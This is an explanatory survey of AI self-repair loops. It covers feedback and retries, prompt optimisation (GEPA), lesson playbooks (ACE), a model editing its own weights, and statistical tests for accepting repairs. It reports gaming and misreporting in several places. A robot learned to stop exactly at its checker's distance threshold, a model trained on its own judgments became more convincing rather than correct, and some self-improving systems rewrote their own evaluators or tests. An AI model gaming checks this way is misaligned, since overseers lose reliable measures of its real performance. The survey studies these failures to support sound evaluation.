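The blog post *Repair is just solving in disguise* describes a code-writing model with 160 million weights that was trained on 497 failed programs, each with an explanation and a working repair. On a test of 30 problems, five of the model's failures were real errors in logic, and it repaired none of them. This is an extreme case, because the model also failed all 25 problems in a fresh set and had apparently memorised its benchmark. Repair can be much easier than solving when the error message makes the change obvious, as with an unused import, or when the model slipped on a problem it usually gets right.

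In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave small models a big advantage by showing them the right answers. Eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights first answered questions about mathematics, logic and sport. For each question a model got wrong, it was given its own reasoning, its wrong answer and the right answer, and wrote a hint of one to three sentences that didn't give the answer away. It then tried the question again with the hint but without the right answer.

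Accuracy rose by an average of 4.4 percentage points. For a model that started at 70%, that would mean fixing about one failure in seven. Only failed questions got a second attempt, so accuracy couldn't fall. Telling the model only that its last answer was wrong, without a hint, still raised accuracy by 2.45 points. The hints therefore seem to have added about two points, but the comparison is rough because the retries without hints covered only 31 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset and asked for just a final answer.

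These results are weaker evidence about how well ideal feedback would work, because the models wrote the hints themselves. A hint can fail because it is bad or because the model can't use it. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan read the hints and found many that were too general, illogical or empty. Longer hints were associated with smaller gains, and the long ones often repeated themselves or continued the text of the problem. Good feedback can help models of this size far more, as GPT-4o's critiques did for Qwen2.5-7B in the Critique-GRPO experiments, though those critiques may have given away much of the solution.

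Showing a model its failed attempt can make later attempts worse. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compared ways of using repeated attempts at programming problems, with models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. The simplest was to start afresh each time. Other versions showed the model its failed program with either the real error output or a placebo that carried no useful information. The real output was not measurably better than the placebo. The two smaller models scored six to seven points lower with the placebo than when starting afresh, perhaps because the failed program drew them back to the same bad approach. The 7-billion-weight model did about equally well either way, but asking it to reflect in writing used 2.5 times as many tokens.

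Feedback is more useful when it contains something the model couldn't have worked out. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models revised flawed responses with and without outside feedback. On realistic examples, a large model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without the feedback and 89% with it, while a small model's rate rose from 26% to 53%. This comparison favours feedback because success meant fixing the particular problem the feedback raised, which a model without the feedback had to guess. But users often do want something that isn't clear from their first request.

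Models don't make full use of good feedback either. *Feedback Friction* (2025) documents this and rules out several explanations, including the models' confidence in their first answers and the difficulty of the reasoning. Changing how the models sampled their answers helped only modestly.

Showing that a retry succeeded because of the diagnosis requires comparing the feedback with equally detailed feedback about something else. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) makes this comparison for agents that control robots by writing code. If a robot grasps an object but doesn't lift it, the matching feedback is to call the lifting function after the grasp. The control is feedback meant for a different kind of failure on the same task. If the control helps just as much, the agent probably needed a general reminder about the task rather than a diagnosis of its mistake.

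### Turning failures into better prompts

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses records of failures to rewrite prompts. The system under repair may be one model or a chain of model calls, each with its own prompt. In each round, GEPA runs the system on a few training problems and collects the reasoning, the tool calls and any text that the grader produced, such as compiler errors. A language model reads these records along with one of the prompts, looks for the instructions that led to the successes and failures, and writes a new version of the prompt. GEPA tries the new prompt on the same problems. If the score goes up, GEPA adds the prompt to a pool of candidates and scores it on a larger validation set.

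A search that always revises the prompt with the highest average score tends to get stuck. GEPA instead considers every prompt that does best on at least one validation problem, unless another prompt is at least as good on all of them. It picks one of these candidates at random, favouring those that lead on more problems. A prompt that solves 55 of 100 problems can therefore remain a candidate alongside one that solves 65, if it solves some that the other can't. On four tasks, selecting prompts this way doubled the average gain from about 6 points to more than 12.

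One task was HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The starting prompt for the system's second search did little more than name the inputs and the output. In GEPA's version, the second search was meant to find what the first had missed. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

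The table compares GEPA with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, on Qwen3-8B. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task, and GEPA used about 3,900 on average.

| Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions across several articles | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer, checking claims against articles | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA, getting outside help without leaking private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
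| IFBench, following exact instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA's biggest gains were on tasks where the model had to learn a procedure, such as what to search for next. It did worse than GRPO on competition mathematics, where the procedure is familiar and the difficulty is carrying it out. The lessons in its prompts seem to be mostly about the tasks rather than one model's weaknesses. Prompts that GEPA developed with Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts developed with GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

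*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026), a later replication, ran GEPA on two newer reasoning models and had mixed results. On a set of mathematics problems, GEPA raised Qwen3.8-27B from 82.8% to 90.4% and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 85.2% to 90.8%, although DeepSeek's gain came mainly from giving complete answers in a form that the checker could read. On HotpotQA it helped neither model, and for Qwen it kept the starting prompt. This doesn't really contradict the earlier result, because Giummarra and colleagues supplied the relevant articles along with some irrelevant ones, so the models didn't need to learn to search.

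GEPA uses most of its attempts for validation, and researchers have since tried to reduce that number. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) uses 20 full validations where GEPA used 30. One or another of its variants came first in seven of ten combinations of model and dataset, though having several variants gave it more chances to win.

### Keeping a list of lessons

GEPA rewrites a whole prompt at a time. This is risky when the text is a long memory built up over many tasks, because the model may summarise it and lose the details. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from AppWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps. An agent with a memory of 18,282 tokens had an accuracy of 66.7%. At the next update, the model rewrote the memory in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, lower than the 63.7% the agent had scored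 with no memory.

The ACE method stores lessons as separate entries in a list, called a playbook. After each task, a model acting as the "reflector" reads the attempt and any feedback and draws out lessons. The same model, acting as the "curator", turns them into short entries. Ordinary code then adds these to the list and removes near-duplicates, so no model rewrites the whole list. Each entry has counters for how often the model has marked it as helpful or harmful.

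The main experiments used DeepSeek-V3.1 in every role. The playbooks came from training tasks, and the scores below are for separate test tasks. FiNER involves labelling items in financial reports, and Formula involves financial calculations.

| | AppWorld | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| No playbook | 42.4 | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| ACE, without reference answers | 57.2 | 71.1 | 83.0 |
| ACE, with reference answers | 59.4 | 78.3 | 85.5 |

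In AppWorld, ACE barely needed reference answers, because running the code shows whether it works. A wrong label in FiNER produces no error message, and almost all of the gain disappeared without reference answers. When ACE instead built its playbook during the test, again without reference answers, accuracy on FiNER fell 3.4 points below the model's score with no playbook. Zhang and colleagues attribute such losses to misleading lessons that enter the playbook when there is no reliable feedback.

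Bad lessons can do much more damage than that. In *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used ACE to build playbooks for three open-weight models with 9 to 31 billion weights. Across 11 combinations of model, benchmark and type of feedback, the first playbook helped in five, made little difference in two and did harm in four. The worst playbook of all lowered the score by 69.6 points.

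Even the order of the training tasks could matter. In one AppWorld experiment, Qwen3.8-27B scored 78.4 without a playbook. Pham and colleagues then built three playbooks from the same training tasks in different orders, with which the model scored 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0. Random sampling also differed between the runs, so order may not be the only reason the scores varied.

The harm could come from lessons that look sensible. One was to always give a non-empty answer when marking a task as complete. Many AppWorld tasks require the agent to do something but not to return an answer. With rules like this in the prompt, the model gave an answer on 69.0% of those tasks, compared with 37.5% without them. The model had tagged the rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. It was using the rule in every task, including the ones it passed, so it had no results without the rule to compare against.

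Pham and colleagues measured the effect of lessons by leaving some out at random. Their method sorts a playbook into eight blocks of related lessons and, before each practice task, flips a coin for every block to decide whether the agent sees it. The difference in success between tasks with and without a block estimates its effect. The method keeps the blocks that help and repeats the process for several playbooks. It then uses the version that scores best on fresh practice tasks, or no playbook if that scores best.

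Across ACE and a similar memory system, agents averaged 54.1 with no playbook and 55.5 with the whole one, so the untested lessons helped very little. The average was 53.8 when the model chose which lessons to keep and 66.9 when the randomised test was used instead. The test needs many practice tasks and a way to grade them, but every task provides evidence about all eight blocks.

### How a model edits its own weights

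A model must reread the lessons in its prompt for every task. Fan and colleagues instead had a model repair itself by editing its weights. Each session began with a report on the model's attempts at 256 practice problems, including how many answers were right and how many had run out of tokens. The model could read all of those answers, run up to 200 pieces of Python code to inspect or replace its weights, and request up to 20 runs of itself to test an edit or take measurements. An edit affected only these runs, while the model doing the editing kept its original weights.

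The measurements were of hidden states, the long lists of numbers that each layer of a language model produces for each token and passes to the next layer. In one session, the 27-billion-weight model had run out of tokens on 80.5% of its practice answers, but 96% of those it had finished were correct. It inferred that its reasoning was sound but that it had trouble reaching a conclusion. It then averaged its hidden states separately over 20 finished answers and 20 unfinished ones. The difference between the two averages gave a direction, $u$, along which the two groups differed.

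The edit weakens that direction in what a layer writes. If $W$ is one of the matrices that produce the layer's output, the new matrix is

$$W' = W - \alpha uu^{\top}W.$$

Here $u$ has length one, so $uu^{\top}W$ is the part of $W$ that writes along $u$. The edit subtracts a fraction $\alpha$ of that part and leaves everything at right angles to $u$ unchanged. For example, if a matrix would write (10, 3) and $u$ points along the first coordinate, then with $\alpha = 0.05$ the edited matrix writes (9.5, 3).

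The model first tried such edits in its late layers, where the two groups of answers differed most, but they mostly did harm in its tests. A 5% reduction in layer 8 did better in all three of its tests, and the model submitted it. Accuracy on 490 held-out problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%, a statistically significant but small gain.

The larger gains came from a second version of the experiment. Before the model could submit an edit, the software tested it on 256 practice problems that the model couldn't see, and the model then decided whether to go ahead. In five of eight sessions it withdrew. Three of those sessions produced no edit worth keeping, and in the other two the hidden test showed almost no gain. The three submitted edits had these results on the same 490 problems:

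| Session | Edit | Accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised one setting, the time-step bias, by 3.0 in seven layers | 57.8% | +0.5, not significant |
| 2 | The formula above in layer 63, with $\alpha$ at 5 | 61.3% | +4.0 |
| 8 | Raised the time-step bias by 0.5 in 48 layers | 63.8% | +6.6 |

With $\alpha$ at 5, the formula reverses a direction and makes it four times as strong, instead of weakening it. The best edit didn't use the formula. It changed the time-step bias, which affects how quickly certain layers forget earlier text. The model's explanation was that faster forgetting keeps long reasoning from getting stuck, but the accuracy gain doesn't confirm this.

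In these paired comparisons, the original and edited models each answered every problem eight times with the same random seeds, and the test used the difference between their scores on each problem, so the mix of easy and hard problems can't favour either model. Using the same logic as the earlier comparison of two prompts, Fan and colleagues randomly flipped the signs of these differences many times to see how often chance alone would produce an average difference this large. For sessions 2 and 8, that probability was below one in 100,000.

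Each session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the one before, so the repairs didn't build on one another even though accuracy rose with every submission. If session 8 had come first, the later edits would have lowered the score. On the hidden test, the weakest edit (session 1) and the best (session 8) both showed a gain of 2.5 points.

### Ending repetition or reasoning better

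The most striking failures were answers that repeated themselves endlessly, but these loops were too rare to explain the whole gain in accuracy. Only 5.6% of the original model's answers ended in a loop, so correcting all of them would have raised accuracy by at most 5.6 points, and the best edit raised it by 6.6.

Unfinished answers of all kinds are a better explanation. The original model hit its 16,384-token limit on 33.6% of answers, and unfinished answers count as wrong. The best edit reduced that share to 26.1%. Dividing right answers by finished answers gives the model's accuracy on the answers it finished.

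| Model | Answers finished | Right, of all answers | Right, of finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.4% | 57.2% | 86.1% |
| After session 2's edit | 71.2% | 61.3% | 86.1% |
| After session 8's edit | 73.9% | 63.8% | 86.3% |

The last column hardly changes, so nearly all of the gain can be attributed to the model finishing more answers. The earlier, smaller edit followed the same pattern. It produced 289 right answers where the original model had been wrong, and in 276 of those cases the original had run out of tokens.

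The edit may still have improved reasoning somewhat. Answers that run out of tokens probably tend to be for harder problems, so the newly finished ones might be right less often than the rest, which would have lowered the figures in the last column. A model that stops repeating work it has already done is also reasoning better in a sense. Giving the original model a longer token limit would help settle the question. If it then reached about 64%, the edit would have made the model quicker without enabling it to solve anything new, which would still be useful because long answers cost money.

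Smaller models from the same family did much worse. The 2-billion-weight model never ran a test, and about 90% of its code runs failed. At one point it described itself as a text model with no actual weights to edit. The 4-billion-weight model added random noise to its weights. In each of its 17 paired tests, the original solved 40% to 50% of the problems and the edited version solved none. The model still kept adding changes and withdrew them only at the end. The 9-billion-weight model tested its edits only on problems it already failed, so the tests couldn't detect a loss of accuracy. It submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

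Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. Their evidence is one complete session per smaller model, all from a single family. The comparison also isn't quite even, because the 27-billion-weight model withdrew its edit too when it had the same token limit as the others. It succeeded only in sessions with shorter answers, which let it run more tests. But a shortage of tests can't explain why the 4- and 9-billion-weight models failed. They used 19 and 20 of their 20 runs and mostly ignored or misread the results.

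### Repairing a damaged copy

When an edit doesn't help, it can be hard to tell whether the model chose badly or whether no simple edit would have worked. Fan and colleagues therefore created a fault they knew could be repaired. In a copy of the 27-billion-weight model, they overwrote eight consecutive rows of one matrix in layer 30 with random noise 200 times as large as the typical spread of that matrix's values. The copy then solved none of 200 held-out text problems.

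The undamaged model repaired the damaged copy. It was told only that some of the copy's values were corrupted, not which ones or how. It never read the original weights, and it measured and tested only the damaged copy. This is closer to one model repairing another than to a model repairing itself. The damaged copy could hardly have done the repair, since it couldn't solve a single problem.

The model first identified the earliest layers as the likely source of the damage, and its first edits failed. It then compared the largest value in each output matrix with the median. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most about 162 in the others. The model wrote a rule that capped every value at 15 times the median and applied it to the damaged matrix and 19 others.

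Accuracy on the text problems rose from zero to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Capping only the damaged matrix would have raised accuracy to 55.0%. The model found the fault but also changed 19 undamaged matrices, which removed much of the benefit.

The same repair worked on images, although the model had tested it only on text. Across 600 problems from six image benchmarks, the damaged copy got 7.3% right and the repaired copy got 70.2%, which is 83% of the undamaged model's accuracy of 84.3%. On one benchmark, which involves clicking the right place on a screen, the repair raised the score from zero to 89%, and the undamaged model scored 93%.

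The repair didn't recover the lost values. The new rows were essentially uncorrelated with the originals, but they were small enough that they no longer overwhelmed everything else. The model could evidently work without the right values in those eight rows. In a preliminary test on easy problems, noise with 60 times the normal spread lowered accuracy by only about three points.

The models with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights all failed to repair damaged copies of themselves. The 9-billion-weight model printed a figure showing that the spread of values in the damaged matrix was about eight times that in any other, but it did not act on it. This fault was unusually easy to find, because it had a single cause and a short program that looked for extreme values could have located it. A tendency to misread word problems is unlikely to be so obvious in the weights.

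## Deciding whether to keep a repair

The simplest acceptance test is to score the repaired model and keep the repair if the score goes up. Many loops apply this rule repeatedly to the same small set of problems. Such a loop will show progress even if none of its repairs has any effect, because scores vary by chance and the loop keeps the repairs that happened to score higher.

### Progress from useless repairs

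Chen and colleagues, who audited studies of recursive self-improvement, work out how much false progress to expect. Suppose a loop scores the original model and then 99 proposed repairs, none of which affects true accuracy. It accepts a repair whenever the score beats the best so far. The first repair has a one in two chance of beating the original, since the two scores differ only by luck. The second has to beat two earlier scores, so its chance is one in three, and the last has a one in 100 chance. The expected number of accepted repairs is

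$$\frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1{100} \approx 4.2.$$

The log would therefore record about four improvements. If true accuracy is 50% and each score comes from 200 fresh problems, the standard deviation of a score is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/200}$, or about 3.54 points. The highest of 100 such scores is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the true value, so the expected false gain is $2.51 \times 3.54 \approx 8.9$ points. On new problems, the final model would still average 50%. If the loop tried 1,000 useless repairs, it would accept about 6.5 and report a larger false gain of about 11.5 points.

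This calculation assumes that the errors in the scores are independent. Most loops reuse one set of problems, so a repair that changes few answers has a score with most of the same error as the previous version's. If a useless repair changed 20 of 200 answers at random, the difference between the two scores would have a standard deviation of only 2.2 points. If it changed none, the loop would never accept it. The 8.9 points are a reference value, and a real loop's false gain could be quite different.

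*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured the problem in real loops that edited the prompts of small Qwen models and scored each edit on 40 problems. When no real gain was available, loops that kept any edit with a higher score accepted 13 to 21 edits per run. On separate problems, 72% to 100% of those edits brought no improvement, and the most fragile model lost 4.9 points. The loops accepted far more edits than the null calculation predicts, probably because they rescored the current prompt each round. With rescoring, a lucky score doesn't carry over to the next round, so a useless edit has a nearly even chance of being accepted each time.

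### What to compare

A better test runs the old and new versions on the same held-out problems. *EvalRx* builds this comparison into its promotion rule, which accepts repair $r_t$ to the current version $v_t$ only if $A_t = 1$:

$$A_t = \mathbf{1}[\text{Verify}(h_t)]\;\mathbf{1}[\Delta_{\text{target}}(r_t; v_t) > \delta_{\min}]\;\mathbf{1}[R_{\text{non-target}}(r_t; v_t, v_0) \le \rho_{\max}]\;\mathbf{1}[\text{tier}(r_t) \le L_{\max}].$$

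Each $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't, so a single failed condition blocks the repair. The diagnosis $h_t$ must have passed its own test. The gain on the behaviour under repair must exceed a minimum, $\delta_{\min}$, because a large enough test can detect gains too small to justify a longer prompt or a slower model. Losses on other behaviours must stay within $\rho_{\max}$. The last condition limits how invasive the repair can be, on a scale that runs from changing prompts to changing weights.

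The rule measures losses against the original version, $v_0$, as well as the current one. Suppose the limit is two points and each repair lowers the model's score on general knowledge by one point. Every repair passes when compared with the version just before it, and after ten rounds the model has lost ten points. Compared with the original, the third repair already fails. (The experiments in *EvalRx* never went beyond one accepted repair per setting, so this safeguard is untested.)

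The sign test used earlier for the two prompts can show whether a gain is likely to be luck. The ChartQA repair fixed 45 cases and broke six, and the chance of a useless repair doing that well is

$$\frac{1}{2^{51}}\sum_{k=45}^{51}\binom{51}{k} \approx 9.2 \times 10^{-9}.$$

The same calculation gives these results for other repairs:

| Repair | Fixed | Broken | Chance of doing this well if useless |
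|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing charts (ChartQA) | 45 | 6 | 1 in 109 million |
| Verifying answers about audio (MMAU) | 30 | 8 | 1 in 4,200 |
| Copying words strictly (word sorting) | 22 | 5 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Listing conditions (the arithmetic example) | 12 | 4 | 1 in 26 |

The sign test doesn't show whether the losses are acceptable. The original model got about 63 of the ChartQA cases right, and the repair broke nearly a tenth of them. That may be worth accepting for 45 fixes, depending on which charts the model now misreads.

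The promotion rule, read strictly, would reject the audio repair because the tests supported none of its diagnoses. An engineer who only wants a higher score could reasonably drop the requirement that tests support the diagnosis.

### Keeping the test separate from the repair

In *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026), a language model writes text-matching rules that find personal information in court decisions, then revises the rules based on their failures. The system keeps a revision only if it raises precision or doesn't lower the F1 score on held-out text. Precision is the share of matches that are correct, and F1 combines it with the share of items found.

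| Version | F1 on dates, codes and quantities | F1 on names, places and similar items |
|---|---|---|
| First rules, never revised | 74.2 | 7.4 |
| Revised without the held-out check | 63.2 | 38.2 |
| Revised with the held-out check | 83.5 | 44.4 |

Without the check, the revisions drifted towards fitting the failures the model had seen. Rules for dates and codes ended up worse than the unrevised versions. Results vary by about three points in either direction across repeated runs, so the 20-point difference in the first column is convincing, but the six-point difference in the second is less so.

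Even a held-out check can be misleading if it includes too few relevant cases. One rule for quantities matched only two held-out phrases, both correctly, but on the final test it also matched case numbers such as 1432/03. *RuleChef* therefore ranks rules by a cautious estimate of precision, the Wilson lower bound. At the usual 95% confidence level, two correct matches out of two give an estimate of 34%, while 95 out of 100 give 89%.

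Held-out problems also become a less reliable test as they are reused. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* that choosing the best of several candidates and testing over many rounds would produce false acceptances even with fresh problems each time. Reusing the problems adds another danger, because the loop bases later proposals on earlier results and so gradually fits its repairs to the test.

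*PACE* limits the error in each decision by treating the test as a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 for each problem the new version fixes, and halves it for each one the new version breaks. The loop can stop and accept the repair as soon as the stake reaches 20, for example after eight fixes in a row. For a useless repair tested on suitable problems, the chance of reaching 20 is at most 5%, however long the test runs. This limit applies to each repair separately, so 100 useless repairs could lead to about five false acceptances.

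REUSE, the method of Sun and colleagues, limits the chance of even one false acceptance in the whole run. It tells the loop only which repair it accepted, if any, and never reveals a score. Each comparison in round $t$, after $p$ earlier acceptances, gets an error allowance of

$$\delta = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,K\,H}, \qquad H = K^p\binom{t-1}{p}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the error allowed over the whole run, $K$ is the number of candidates per round, and $H$ is the number of possible histories of earlier acceptances. The factors in $t$ and $p$ keep the sum of the allowances from exceeding $\alpha$, however long the run. The loop gets no information from the test except the acceptance decisions, so covering every possible history also covers any repair the loop could have fitted to the test.

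Suppose $\alpha$ is 5%, the loop proposes one repair per round, and half of each allowance goes to the sign test. (REUSE uses the other half to estimate the size of the gain.) In the first round, a result must have less than about a one in 160 chance of happening by luck. The three *EvalRx* repairs in the table would pass, and the arithmetic repair would fail. By the tenth round, after two acceptances, the threshold is one in 1.9 million, and only the ChartQA repair would pass. A small test can't provide evidence that strong for a modest repair. Even a repair that changed 20 of 200 answers, all from wrong to right, would fail, because the chance of that happening by luck is about one in a million.

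In the main experiment, a language model spent 200 rounds proposing changes to a program that predicts forest types. Sun and colleagues ran each acceptance rule 30 times and measured true gains on 50,000 separate examples. These are the results for a 2,000-example acceptance test:

| Acceptance rule | Final gain in points | Repairs accepted per run | False acceptances in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
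| Best candidate, if its score is higher | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 |
| Paired test, 5% error per candidate | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 |
| Paired test, 5% divided equally over the run | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 |

The careless rule produced as good a final system as REUSE, even though nearly a fifth of the repairs it accepted were false. Real improvements were evidently common enough to make up for the mistakes. But every repair REUSE accepted was an improvement, which matters if people will reuse the repairs or learn from them.

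An ordinary paired test removed nearly all of the false acceptances. Dividing the 5% allowance equally among the rounds removed the rest, so this experiment doesn't show that counting possible histories was necessary. REUSE may have gained more than equal division because it gives the earliest rounds a much larger allowance. The difference was small with 10,000 test examples, where REUSE gained 7.19 points and equal division gained 6.90.

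A test that reveals only decisions can't also provide an evaluation report, so a loop that uses REUSE needs a separate set of problems to diagnose failures and develop repairs.

### When new problems share the same flaw

A shortcut that works on the problems used for a repair can also work on fresh problems from the same benchmark. In the document collection of OfficeQA, a set of questions about US Treasury bulletins, 95.2% of unit statements such as "in millions" come directly before a table. A repaired scaffold could learn to look for units on the line above a table, which would work equally well on the held-out questions but might fail on documents with a different layout.

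*Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2026) looks for such shortcuts by changing a benchmark's format while keeping its tasks and answers the same. On 21 held-out programming tasks, one system's repaired scaffold scored 8.57 points higher than the original, but this advantage fell to 3.81 points when the layout of the task descriptions and tool outputs changed. The paper's own method, which rejects repairs that depend too much on the format, kept 10.48 points of its 11.43-point advantage. The idea is sound, but the test is small. The scores are consistent with five attempts per task, in which case the first system's loss would amount to five attempts out of 105.

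Errors in grading can also carry over to new problems. Suppose a judge overstates a model's accuracy by five points, and training makes the model's wrong answers more convincing until the judge overstates it by 20. If the same judge grades a new set of problems, the measured gain will be about 15 points too high. Chen and colleagues show that the error depends on how much of the original judge's bias the new judge shares. A different judge that shares half the bias would still inflate the gain by about 7.5 points.

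*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes a model that trained on its own judgments of its answers to grade-school math problems. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that matched the reference answers stayed near 20%. Judges from other model families also became more likely to accept its wrong answers. Three judges from different families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers when all three had to agree.

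Zhou had kept accuracy low by making the model answer without working through the problem. When the model could reason first, it was right about 84% of the time before training, and the gap between approval and accuracy after training was only 8.6 points. A model that is usually right gives a judge few wrong answers to accept. The small gap is therefore weak evidence that approval will track accuracy in a repair loop, which concentrates on problems the model gets wrong.

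The most effective remedy was to make the judge solve the problem and commit to its own answer before using the answer under review. This reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to 1%. The method works only if the judge can solve the problem, and it would be hard to apply to an essay. If reference answers exist, grading the acceptance test against them is simpler.

Fixed checkers can have the same weakness. Chen and colleagues describe a robot-control loop that accepted new skills only after they passed trials on fresh scenes and a held-out task. Its checker counted a reach as successful if the robot came within a certain distance of the object, and the robot learned to stop exactly at that distance. After 123 rounds, the robot had never completed the task. Testing on more scenes wouldn't have helped, because the fault was in what the checker measured.

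### What the evaluation report contributed

A repair can pass every test so far even if the evaluation report was not useful. The model may have improved because it got more practice or more attempts. To find out, researchers can rerun the loop with one component changed.

| Control | What replaces the normal step | What an equal gain would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled reports | Each repair uses a report about an unrelated failure | The details of the report didn't matter |
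| Untargeted data | Training uses the same number of ordinary examples | Extra practice was enough |
| Equal sampling | The original model gets the same amount of computation for more attempts | Extra attempts were enough |

Shuffling works as a control because the repairer still receives a report of normal length and style. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) uses a similar control for small models that tend to repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. Replacing the record of that failure with a different call's failure removed most of the tendency. A bare note that the first attempt had failed also helped, so the diagnosis in the fuller note wasn't what stopped the repetition, though it could still help the model choose a better call.

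*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) compares feedback with unguided revision. When models wrote their own feedback, accuracy after ten attempts ranged from 1.2 points lower to 8.7 points higher than with unguided revision, depending on the task. A loop that measured only the improvement from first attempt to last would have attributed all of it to the feedback, including any gain that unguided revision would also have produced.

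For repairs made by training, the comparison data should match the targeted data in quantity, quality, format and difficulty, and the number of training steps should be the same. If a strong model writes the targeted examples and a weak one writes the ordinary examples, the difference in results may reflect the quality of the writing. Wei and colleagues ran a control close to this for DiagEvo, and it accounted for more than two-thirds of the gain.

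It can be hard for a repair loop to beat an equal number of ordinary attempts. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested loops that repair an agent's scaffold, using three models on 89 command-line tasks. Without access to the tasks' tests, the original scaffold averaged 68.2% in one attempt. Five rounds of repair lowered the average to 67.4%, while letting the model choose the best of five ordinary attempts raised it to 72.3%.

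When the loops could use the tests, the repaired scaffold reached 69.7% and sampling reached 82.0%. This comparison favors sampling, which used the tests to pick the best of five attempts, while the repaired scaffold got only one. When a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, the repaired scaffold scored 79.0% and sampling scored 82.0%. Sampling also has to make five attempts on every future task, whereas a good repair eventually saves more work than it took to make.

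That argument depends on the repair helping with future tasks, and here it didn't. Wang and colleagues used 45 tasks to repair the scaffold, ten others to choose a version, and the remaining 34 to test it. The average on those 34 tasks was 63.2% both before and after the repair.

Repairs did much better in unfamiliar video games. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent has to discover, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 when it could only refine its play and 77.5 when it could also edit its scaffold, with the same limit of 2,000 actions. It wrote tools for tasks such as comparing successive screens. The result shows that scaffold repair can beat further attempts at the same task, but because the repairs were specific to each game, it doesn't show whether the tools would help elsewhere.

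### How often researchers run these tests

Chen and colleagues' census, from October 2026, includes 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 60% tested the final system on tasks not used for selection, and 22% ran the whole loop at least twice and audited the results. Only 37% compared the loop with another method on an equal budget, and 19% included a control with removed or randomised feedback, or a similar control.

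The true figure for unused tasks is probably lower than 60%. An AI assistant did most of the coding, and it tended to give studies too much credit. A person independently coded a random sample, and a third reader settled the disagreements, siding with the person in 174 of 177 cases. Among the 22 studies in that sample that called themselves recursively self-improving, 45% used unused tasks and 14% audited repeated runs. These percentages correspond to only ten and three studies, so they are imprecise, but both samples suggest that most researchers don't test whether their loop would work a second time. (Some may have run tests that they didn't report.)

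One successful run may be unusually lucky. In one of the systems that Chen and colleagues discuss, researchers re-evaluated 23 of the best candidates, and 19 had scored higher on the first evaluation than on later ones. Repeating an evaluation exposes this kind of luck, but only rerunning the loop shows whether it would find a good repair again. The playbooks that Pham and colleagues built from the same tasks in different orders, with scores from 30.0 to 82.5, show how much that can vary. Rerunning a loop that trains a model is expensive, and a team that can afford only one run can still claim to have produced a better model. It just can't claim to have a reliable procedure for producing one. (Showing that the procedure itself gets better takes a further kind of test.)

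### Approval and rollback

*EvalRx* automates the comparison but requires a person to approve any change to the weights, any increase in how invasive repairs may be, and any decision to deploy the result. People also have to decide what the test should protect. The 45 fixes and six failures on ChartQA might be acceptable for a research assistant but not for a system that reads medical charts. It is best to set the minimum gain and the limit on losses before seeing the results, so that a preference for a particular repair doesn't influence them.

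The acceptance rule also needs protection from the loop. In 14 of the 90 studies in the census, the system changed its own evaluator, scoring guide or tests, and eight of those studies reported no fixed outside reference for checking the changes. Without one, a rising score might only mean that the test had become easier.

Rollback is simple if the system saves each version separately. In *EvalRx*, a rejected repair leaves the current version in place, and the original remains available for comparison. If a fault appears after deployment, an engineer can restore the old prompt, unload the adapter or return to the earlier weights. Removing an old repair while keeping the later ones is harder. The later repairs passed their tests with the old one in place, so the new combination needs its own acceptance test. The faulty version may also have written lessons into a memory or examples into a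 training set, and restoring the old weights won't remove those. The engineer can find them only if the system recorded which version wrote each one.

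## Working out how much came from outside the model

A repair can pass a careful acceptance test even if the model being improved contributed very little to it. In *EvalRx*, for example, Claude Code made the repairs, and the models being repaired only answered questions. External shaping is any influence on a repair from outside the model being improved, whether from people, other models, data or written rules. Every loop has some, because somebody chose the goal and wrote the first instructions. An audit has to establish where this influence enters and how different the result would be without it.

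### What "self" can mean

Yang and colleagues allow a self-improving loop to use outside models but not continuing human work. They also require each round to build on the results of earlier ones, so the *EvalRx* experiments, which never went beyond one repair, don't yet qualify.

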